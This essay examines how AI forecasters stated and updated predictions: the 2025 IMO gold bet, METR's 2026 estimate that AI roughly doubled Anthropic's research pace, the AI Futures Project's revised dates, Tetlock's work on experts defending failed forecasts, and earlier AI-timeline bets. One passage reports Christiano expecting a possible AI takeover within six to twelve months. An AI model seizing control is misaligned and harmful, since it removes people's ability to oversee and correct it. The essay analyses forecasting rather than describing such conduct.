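The 2025 problems were unusually poor at showing what AI could do. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where a typical medium problem scores around 25. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that he rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and problem 6 at 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. AI had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad that May. So the gold required nothing harder than AI had already done, and problem 6 was so hard that no language model found even the right answer. A problem moderately easier than problem 6 would have been a better test. Epoch AI had set out before the contest what different results would mean, so its disappointment is more persuasive than a reinterpretation after the fact would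 be.

Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps, in a kind of work that computers can't easily check. Epoch AI also thought the failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes, urged caution because contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas high-quality research takes months or years.

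How the gold was won may have been more informative than the medal itself. Christiano had mainly worried that a specialized theorem prover would get lucky in a year when solving four problems was enough. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, and he was right about problem 6. But OpenAI described its winning model as a general reasoning system with very little training aimed at the olympiad. In *TheBayesian's Shortform* (2025), the forecaster TheBayesian was surprised that a general model could win gold, but not that DeepMind won it, since the previous year's specialized systems might have done so on such easy problems.

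The bet treated these two routes as the same event. A general model that learns to write proofs might soon do other kinds of hard reasoning, so its success is stronger evidence about takeoff than the success of a program built for one contest. Christiano and Yudkowsky could have stated a separate update for each, but they would have had to estimate two more probabilities.

Both men had also expected AI to fail. Yudkowsky won only because he had given a gold a higher probability than Christiano had, and a likelihood ratio between two people can't show whether a third understood the matter better. One commenter had given the gold 30% in advance. Suppose an onlooker had put 45% of their trust in each of the two men and 10% in this commenter. After the gold, the shares should be 26% for Christiano, 52% for Yudkowsky and 22% for the commenter. The commenter's share more than doubles, a larger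 proportional gain than Yudkowsky's. Forecasters can prepare for results that neither view expects by reserving some probability for "something else" and saying roughly what it would predict. If such a result then occurs, both views can become less probable, even if one predicted it better than the other.

### Did anyone make the update?

Christiano wrote that if an AI won gold in some but not all of the four years, without being able to solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". That is exactly what happened in 2025, so he had not quite promised to move to 50%. He gave no figure for this smaller update, but if he counted half of the original evidence, measured in bits, his belief in sudden takeoff should have risen from 30% to about 40%, and his belief in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 32%.

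Much of this movement should have come before July 2025. If Christiano's beliefs after each outcome had stayed the same and he had shared the market's 45% on the eve of the contest, he would already have been at 38% on sudden takeoff, and a full success would have moved him only to 50%. At the market's earlier peak he would have been at about 46%. General opinion had shifted long before the contest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a record in which the median forecast for the first AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. It is therefore difficult to verify a conditional update made years ahead from a single statement after the result, unless the forecaster also publishes how their probability of the milestone changes along the way.

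Just before the contest, Christiano wrote publicly that progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He said his early guesses had been much lower because people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for a machine, and because Yudkowsky had picked the subject on which they most disagreed. He then conceded the bet, but he does not appear to have said how the gold affected his 30% or his 25%.

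Yudkowsky had never said how either result would change his view of takeoff, but he wrote on Manifold that he expected the two of them to work out how the bet had settled from their own viewpoints and "hopefully write that up". Neither seems to have published such an account.

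## A published takeoff forecast against the measured speed-up of AI research

The olympiad bet had a dated forecast and an announced update, but Christiano said it had little bearing on his main reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff. METR published a more relevant result in November 2026, an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had published a forecast in which a speed-up as large as METR's estimate was very unlikely. But nobody had agreed in advance how much such a result should change anyone's mind.

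### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

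METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

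Other ways of analysing the same index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 probably exaggerates the acceleration.

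Faster progress doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check this reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence it found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted passages. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Even the redacted evidence was not decisive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

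Some public evidence came from a small randomized experiment at the end of the month. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The experiment covers only one task, and because it compares two AI models, it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

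### The forecast and the figure of 1.7

The AI Futures Project revised its views several times in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in its authors' *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

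Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had become dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, so they added two other ways to estimate when one will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift method extrapolates how quickly the extra speed doubles, where an uplift of 1.5 means an extra speed of 0.5.

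Kokotajlo's August distribution was the most aggressive in the group. It gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029, and less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then estimated from METR's report that AI's contribution was exactly that factor, 1.7. The inputs were METR's doubled pace and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. There are two natural ways to combine them:

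- If AI supplied 80% of the extra pace, its contribution is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1), or 1.8.
- If AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects, AI's contribution is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74.

Using the measured 1.9 instead of 2 gives 1.72 and 1.67. So 1.7 is a fair summary of METR's central figures, but other readings of the evidence give very different results. This table uses the first method.

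| Overall acceleration | If AI caused 80% of it | If AI caused 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, the low end of METR's informal range | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4, with all developers included | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9, the main estimate for Anthropic | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3, the high end of METR's informal range | 2.60 | 2.00 |

The August forecast was clearly wrong if the main estimate and the 80% figure are both right. With all developers included, AI's contribution is well below 1.7. The company's own index better matches a model of a leading AI project, but a milestone drafted in August could have specified which index to use.

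### From a surprise to a new date

To update their model, Lifland and colleagues ran it with many parameter values and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. This is a form of Bayesian updating, because parameter values that rarely produce the observed result mostly drop out. In the remaining runs, the median date for the SAR was February 2027, three months away.

They then required the runs to also match an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the date later. Most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been climbing more steeply than they would have from 1.2 in May, so the extra condition removed many of the fastest ones.

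Small errors in these inputs greatly change the extrapolation. If AI's contribution rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5 times. Two more periods of the same growth would bring the contribution to 9.6 by November 2027. If the November figure was 1.4 instead of 1.7, the extra speed only doubled, and the same extrapolation gives 2.6.

The group also tried simpler methods. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste put the SAR in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. These methods are not independent, because they rely heavily on data from one company. After weighing them, every member of the group expected the SAR to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

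Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the parameter values and the structure of their model, but they reached no firm conclusion and call the analysis highly preliminary. One of their leading possible explanations concerns AI that codes at close to the Automated Coder's level. They also infer that each additional point on the capabilities index has recently added more to the speed of research than the point before.

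The forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. In the median run that matched METR's estimate, AI's research taste already equalled that of a median researcher in September 2026. If AI's taste really was that good, the SAR could be close. If the speed-up came from coding, it may level off once AI does all the coding and before the SAR arrives, because the SAR must also choose experiments as well as the best human researcher. METR's own tests that month slightly favor the coding explanation, since its staff found none of the AI evaluations that public models designed useful. Anthropic's internal models may be better at designing evaluations, so the test should be repeated on them.

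*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. If measurable progress had continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, it would have been nearly five months behind the scenario by November 2026. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI helps research more at a given level of ability than the scenario assumed, or the figure of 1.7 is too high.

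### Doubts about the measurement

A jump in ability can look like a faster trend if it happens near the end of the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart on the assumption that Claude Mythos Preview, a much larger model than its predecessors, produced a one-time jump. Progress after the jump was still 1.63 times as fast as before. In another version, which allowed ten weeks for the new model to affect research, progress was 1.69 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, it contributed a factor of about 1.5.

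This is a good objection to the exact figure but not to the finding that progress accelerated. dprkay thinks METR may be right about the current pace and that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no other change, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend.

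dprkay lists several causes other than AI. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another favored a cause that Anthropic redacted, described only as a "non-AI factor". Companies may also have been spending a larger share of their training compute on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and that share can't keep doubling. METR's guess of 80% presumably takes account of much of this, but nobody outside can tell how.

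The choice of baseline may also exaggerate the acceleration. Epoch AI had found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, and these models spread during the period METR used for comparison. Suppose the pace doubled from 1 to 2 halfway through that period and then stayed constant. The baseline would average 1.5, so the later pace of 2 would look like an acceleration of 1.33. An earlier change like this could explain almost all of the figure for all developers, but it would leave much of Anthropic's 1.9 unexplained.

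Averages across companies can also mislead in the other direction. Todd reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total would have sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company grew faster than before. Anyone who uses revenue to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, as the AI Futures Project began to do in August, should check each company separately.

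Progress on benchmarks may also not feed back into research at all. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmark scores with companies' internal records suggests that the gap between such tasks and real work can be very large. If AI improves mainly at problems a computer can check, it could gain points on an index twice as fast while adding much less to the parts of research that still depend on people. Acceleration would then have trouble sustaining itself. Lorica still considers the central finding significant, and notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's conclusion about them on trust as well.

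### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra's argument makes the finding easier to check by showing what it implies about algorithmic progress. AI progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling overall progress without faster growth in training compute would require algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's figures.

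Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labor, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore thinks AI may now have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits the forecast. But people have overestimated such gains before. When Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview had multiplied their labor productivity by four, Ryan Greenblatt estimated the true multiple at around 1.6.

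METR's experiment allows a rough independent check. If Opus 4.6 had already made researchers 1.6 times as productive, and Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as productive again, the combined gain is about 2.9 times. That would multiply research output by about 1.7 and overall progress by only about 1.35 to 1.5 on Cotra's assumptions. Anthropic's unreleased models may help more than Fable 5, and a single task may be unrepresentative. Still, the public evidence on productivity fits better with AI having sped up progress about 1.4 times than 1.7 times.

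### Does the result tell us anything about r?

The measured speed-up is weak evidence about r, the returns to software research. Once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating if and only if r is above 1. Before then, progress can accelerate even if r is 0.8, because AI is taking over more of the work.

In METR's simpler timelines model, automating 90% of research tasks multiplies effective labor by ten, and going from 90% to 99% would multiply it by ten again. These gains don't depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which would limit progress after automation was complete. Until then, the lengths of successive doublings would test r only if they were corrected for changes in compute and in the share of work that AI does.

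The result is more informative about whether compute is a strict bottleneck. If extra labor were useless without extra experiments, making researchers ten times as fast would not help. In Forethought's formula, ten times as much labor multiplies research output by 3.2 if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1, by 2.8 if it is 0.83, and by 2.4 if it is 0.71. METR's finding is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero, provided that AI caused the acceleration, but the measurement is much too rough to distinguish between the other three values.

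The measured speed-up also somewhat favors a gradual takeoff. On the gradual view, AI that is still worse than the best researchers should already have a large effect on research. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can reply, as *Foom & Doom 1* suggests, that the important jump will come from a discovery nobody has made yet. Someone with that view could have assigned almost any probability to today's speed-up, and nobody seems to have asked them for one.

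### How severe was the test?

The forecast gave the observed result less than a 4% chance, so it ran a real risk of failure. Lifland and colleagues published their distribution before METR's report and announced the miss themselves within a week. In these respects, the episode is much better than most tests of takeoff models.

However, they compared the forecast with this number only after METR had reported. Their model predicts many things, and even if a model is perfect and makes 20 independent predictions, there is a 56% chance that at least one outcome will fall in a tail to which the model gave 4%. This is only a partial excuse, because the speed-up from AI is central to their model, and any short list of milestones drawn up in August would probably have included it.

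Measurement error weakens the test more. The 4% was the chance that the true speed-up would be at least 1.7, and the chance that an estimate would be that high was greater. Suppose the median of the August distribution was 1.25 and METR's estimate has a standard error of about 25%. Then the chance of an *estimate* of at least 1.7 would have been about 16%. Someone who trusted both the forecast and that error margin should now think the true speed-up is about 1.4.

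Filtering the simulations for runs at 1.7 skips this step. That would be justified if the August distribution was too narrow to deserve any weight, and Lifland and colleagues do think the model was flawed. But a more cautious procedure would have weighted every run by how well it matched METR's estimate, allowing for the estimate's error. Most of the weight would then have gone to runs with a speed-up below 1.7, and the SAR would probably have come later than February.

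A severe test between views also needs a rival that expected the result. Several people had said something relevant beforehand:

| Source | What it expected |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt | A speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026 |
| A METR note from July | An overall speed-up of 2 "in the next year or so" |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | A speed-up of 1.7 about five months later than it happened |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier | A speed-up of at least 1.5 |

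Mowshowitz gives the first and last of these figures. Greenblatt's range was about right if the figure for all developers is the better guide, and much too low otherwise.

The July note by METR (2026) comes closest to a rival forecast, though METR said only that a speed-up of 2 "could happen" and gave no probability. A generous reading is an even chance, spread evenly over twelve months, which gives about 17% by early November. Kokotajlo's distribution gives less than 4%, so the result would favor the note by at least 4 to 1, or two bits. However, METR guessed that researchers would need to be 3.5 times as productive, well below Cotra's ten, so the note may have been partly right for the wrong reason. In another review in May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating it completely, but gave no probability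 there either.

Anthropic came closest to the right number, but it had access to internal figures, so its accuracy is not evidence for any particular theory of takeoff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled the pace. In a confidential version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up.

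Mowshowitz says he was not surprised either and asks why so many others were. He may well have had the better view, but without a number from before November, nobody can say how much credit he deserves.

### What an agreed update would have changed

The question was foreseeable, since METR had run a pilot study on forecasting this kind of acceleration the year before. That study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), noted that experts still disagreed significantly about it.

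Kokotajlo could have worked out his conditional update in August. He gave the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he gave a speed-up of 1.7 by November at most a 4% chance. If he had announced that such a speed-up would raise the 50% to 95%, then a smaller speed-up would have had to lower it to (50% − 0.04 × 95%) / 0.96, or about 48%. The more likely outcome would have barely changed his forecast, but readers would have known beforehand how much the other outcome would raise it.

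Without that commitment, the group chose its methods after seeing the result. Those methods gave median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, so the choice among them could move the forecast by well over a year. The final forecasts may be sensible, but nobody can separate the effect of METR's report from that of new methods and other evidence. Lifland and colleagues say only that the report was the biggest single reason they changed their forecasts.

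The sceptics had not said in advance what result would count against their view either. If a critic had said in August that a speed-up of 1.4 across all developers would count against slow progress, the same report would have tested that view too. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, is a partial exception. In the rest of the title, the author promises that he would "radically shorten" his timelines, though he doubted that the condition held. Cotra's figure of ten times is far above four, so anyone who accepts her reasoning should think that later models have now met a similar condition. The author gave no new date, so it is hard to say whether he has kept his promise.

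Anthropic did attach consequences to a threshold. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company's stock-market filing said that it "may imminently meet" it. There was a similar argument over the summer. Brinsa recounts that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rule for close calls and an outside judge would have settled these disputes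 sooner.

### Who changed their forecasts

People had disagreed widely before the report. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a chance of at least 60% that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had put its author's probability of full automation by the same date at slightly below 30%, up from about 15%. The two forecasts were of nearly the same thing, and a speed-up of 1.7 in 2026 would have been a natural milestone for comparing them.

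In early 2022 Christiano gave transformative AI by 2040 a probability of 25%. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. He has moved the date much closer without adopting Yudkowsky's view of a sudden takeoff. In 2021 he already expected AI to make research accelerate ever more quickly, so he could keep his view of takeoff's shape.

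The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano that month, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and thinks many of them should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress.

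## How people respond when their stated predictions fail

The AI Futures Project announced its missed forecast within a week and changed its dates. Most experts are slower to revise their views, according to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent nearly twenty years collecting predictions from specialists in politics and economics. In one part of his research, he asked them in advance how strongly an event would count for or against their views, then checked whether they changed their minds accordingly.

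### Reputational bets

Tetlock described this work in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Before an event, he asked each expert how confident they were in their own account of the forces at work. He also asked how likely the event was if that account was right, and how likely it was if the most influential rival account was right. The last two answers give a likelihood ratio, so he could use Bayes's rule to calculate how confident the expert should be afterwards. He called this a *reputational bet*, because the expert had staked some of their account's credibility on the result. After the event, he asked again how confident they were.

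People's responses depended on which of two styles of thinking they had, which Tetlock named using Isaiah Berlin's labels. *Hedgehogs* explain most things with one big idea, while *foxes* draw on many smaller ones and distrust grand theories. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, reports that when their forecasts failed, hedgehogs changed their beliefs on average by 19% as much as Bayes's rule required, and foxes by 59%. When their forecasts succeeded, the averages were 80% for hedgehogs and 60% for foxes. Another summary, Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, adds that hedgehogs sometimes changed their beliefs in the wrong direction.

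To see how these percentages affect someone's beliefs, suppose an expert is 75% confident in their account of a country's politics. They think a coup has a 20% chance of happening if their account is right and a 60% chance if their rival's is right.

| Confidence in own account | Bayes's rule | Fox | Hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a coup | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| After no coup | 86% | 81% | 84% |
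| On average, if the rival is right | 64% | 69% | 76% |

Even if the rival is right, the test makes the hedgehog slightly more confident on average. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the hedgehog's confidence would tend to settle near 85%.

Bayes's rule is a demanding standard because it assumes that the 20% and the 60% really follow from the two accounts. An expert whose prediction fails might learn that they had misjudged what their own account implied, which would justify a smaller update. But the same doubt would justify a smaller update after a success, because the numbers are no more reliable when the prediction comes true. The foxes' 59% and 60% are about what we would expect if they discounted their forecasts equally after failures and successes, but an equal discount can't produce 19% and 80%.

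Tetlock's experts also recalled their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and their rivals' as less accurate, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. They had given the rival view little weight when they made the forecasts. The expert in the example should put the overall chance of a coup at 30%, but LeCompte reports that experts usually gave probabilities as if their own account were certain, which here would mean 20%.

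### Seven defences

Tetlock listed seven ways experts explained away failed predictions. The middle column of this table applies them to the battery milestone, and the last column gives what would make each one legitimate.

| Defence | Takeoff version | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "Battery laboratories never got the best models." | The forecast listed access to models as an assumption |
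| A shock intervened | "A war cut off the supply of chips." | The shock was about equally likely on both views, and would have caused a miss on either |
| It almost happened | "AI sped up battery research by 80%." | The near miss was more likely on the forecaster's view than on the rival's |
| It will happen later | "The doubling will come by 2030." | The forecast gave probabilities for later dates |
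| Nobody can predict such things | "AI progress is chaotic." | The forecaster refuses credit for successes as well |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn people too early." | It can excuse a warning, but not a probability |
| It was bad luck | "I only said 60%." | The likelihood ratio already allows for bad luck |

Bad luck is the easiest explanation to misuse, because it is often true. The required update already allows for it, which is why a miss lowers Clara's confidence in gradual takeoff from 60% to 40% rather than to zero. If she also cites bad luck as a reason to stay at 60%, she counts it twice.

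The timing defence can be reasonable. Suppose the gradual camp gave the battery milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2028 and 85% by the end of 2030, while the sudden camp gave it 10% and 20%. If the milestone is missed in 2028, the gradual view still implies a 63% chance of reaching it in the next two years, and the sudden view 11%, so the second deadline is nearly as good a test as the first. But Clara's confidence in the gradual view has already fallen to 40%, and a second miss would lower it to 22%.

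If the forecaster never gave a date or a number, nobody can do this calculation. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean any probability from 10% to 90%. They add that forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed can always say the event nearly happened or will happen eventually.

A defence of a failed prediction can protect someone's confidence without being rational. Tetlock's 2002 chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, treats whether a defence protects confidence and whether it is rational as separate questions. One way to distinguish a rational defence from a merely protective one is to check whether people allow their rivals the same excuse. In *Expert Political Judgment*, they mostly didn't. Hedgehogs claimed credit for their own near misses and refused it to the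 other side. Tetlock also tried giving everyone partial credit for near misses, but the hedgehogs matched the foxes only when the credit was implausibly generous.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets and keep "Lakatosian scorecards" to encourage each other to honour them. The name refers to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged a research programme by whether it kept making successful new predictions or only patched up its failures.

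### A test that rivals designed together

Neuroscientists have tried something close to this. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a system's power to act on itself as a unified whole. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which Stanislas Dehaene advocates, associates it with the broadcast of information across much of the brain. The Cogitate Consortium, a group that favoured neither theory, worked with supporters of both to test them against each other.

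The supporters and the consortium agreed on the experiment, the conflicting predictions and how to interpret each result, and preregistered all of it. The results appeared in *Nature* as Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. 256 people looked at clearly visible images, such as faces and letters, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity with scanners and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

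| Question | IIT predicted | GNWT predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent the image? | The back of the cortex is enough | The prefrontal cortex takes part | Both regions carried information, but the prefrontal cortex lacked some details |
| When? | For as long as the image is visible | In a burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Some sustained activity at the back, and almost no burst at the end |
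| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, throughout | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | No sustained synchrony at the back, and some between frontal and visual areas |

Each theory therefore failed at least one test its own supporters had approved, but neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of IIT emphasized the activity at the back of the cortex and argued that the electrodes covered too little of that area to rule out the synchrony their theory predicted. Dehaene emphasized the frontal activity and suggested that people might not have consciously noticed the moment an image disappeared.

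Both explanations are versions of the first defence, that the test was flawed. Either could be correct, and each suggests a further experiment, as the hypothesis of an unseen planet did for Uranus. But both sides had accepted the task and the electrodes before anyone collected data, and if they already thought either might hide the effect, they could have said so in the preregistration.

The collaboration did not make the wider argument friendlier. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a low point in 2023, after the first results, when more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

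The preregistration did not specify how much a failed prediction should change confidence in a theory. If Dehaene had given the second burst a 90% chance if GNWT was true and 30% if it was false, its absence would have counted against GNWT by 7 to 1. If he had said 60% and 40%, the ratio would have been only 1.5 to 1. Without such numbers, supporters could accept the failure and still decide for themselves that it mattered little. Ferrante and colleagues call for a quantitative framework for testing theories. According to the Cogitate Consortium, the project also took seven years from the first meeting to publication, and some forecasters now expect takeoff to leave less time than that.

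A related bet ended more clearly. In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, later a supporter of IIT, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, and the magazine Nautilus reports that Cogitate's results supported his concession. He then offered to make the same bet for another 25 years. This is about the most respectable form of the timing defence, because he settled the first bet and set a new deadline. His case also shows that people can honour a bet without changing their minds about the theory behind it.

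### The bet against short timelines

In April 2022, an essay on the forum LessWrong argued that AI had more than a 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The researchers Barnett and Besiroglu thought this estimate was much too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would meet no more than one of seven milestones. They offered even odds for a deadline at the start of 2026, and 3 to 1 in their own favour for the start of 2030.

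Seven months later, when Matthew Barnett had come to expect that he would lose, he went back over the list.

| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of the MMLU exam | The trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A single training run using over 10^30 operations or $1 billion of hardware | Compute was doubling every six months, so the trend alone would lose this |
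| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest coding problems in the APPS benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass its tests |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at human speed | Probably still right |
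| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

The bet's terms carefully excluded results from models that had seen the test questions and required an error rate below 1% for the dishwashing milestone. But nobody had checked how hard the milestones were. Barnett wrote on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he hadn't noticed that past trends implied a loss unless progress slowed down a lot. The threshold also made the bet easier to lose. If the seven milestones were independent, a 23% chance of each would give both sides an even chance of winning.

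The odds did not match the disagreement either. Someone who took the 2030 bet had to risk three dollars to win one, so it was worthwhile only if they thought AI had at least a 75% chance of meeting two milestones. One commenter objected that a person could believe the original essay's 30% estimate and still turn the bet down. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but made it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Only two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against $500 on the 2026 bet, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 bet. Another commenter wondered what this implied about the many forum members who professed short timelines.

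#### How Barnett changed his mind

Barnett's bet first began to look worse when scores on the MATH benchmark rose sharply. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but he brought forward his median date for AGI by only a few years because he concluded that he had learned more about the test than about AI. He had just downloaded the problems and found many surprisingly easy, and the previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model.

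This was the "flawed test" defence again. Barnett's observation was correct, though he could have made it before he offered the bet. One of the people betting against him answered that the score, even if it was easy to get, still revealed abilities that Barnett hadn't known language models had. This opponent then offered a second bet at the same odds, with MATH replaced by anything that better captured what Barnett had originally meant, which is a good way to test such a defence. Barnett declined, saying that he had been careless the first time and didn't want to spend long looking for a replacement.

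Barnett made his large update in December 2022, when he moved his median date for transformative AI from about 2070 to 2047 in *Updating my AI timelines*. He defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 30% in a year, or something comparably important. None of the reasons he listed was a milestone from the bet. ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could follow long chains of reasoning, and his own forecasting model gave a median of 2037. He now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20, and he had noticed that almost everyone else was also moving to earlier dates.

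Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu in December, both at least two years before the first deadline. AI later reached the mathematics and benchmark milestones, but not the dishwashing and driving ones. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a later debate in which Barnett argued for the shorter timelines, with a median of 2035 to 2040 for American economic growth to exceed 5%.

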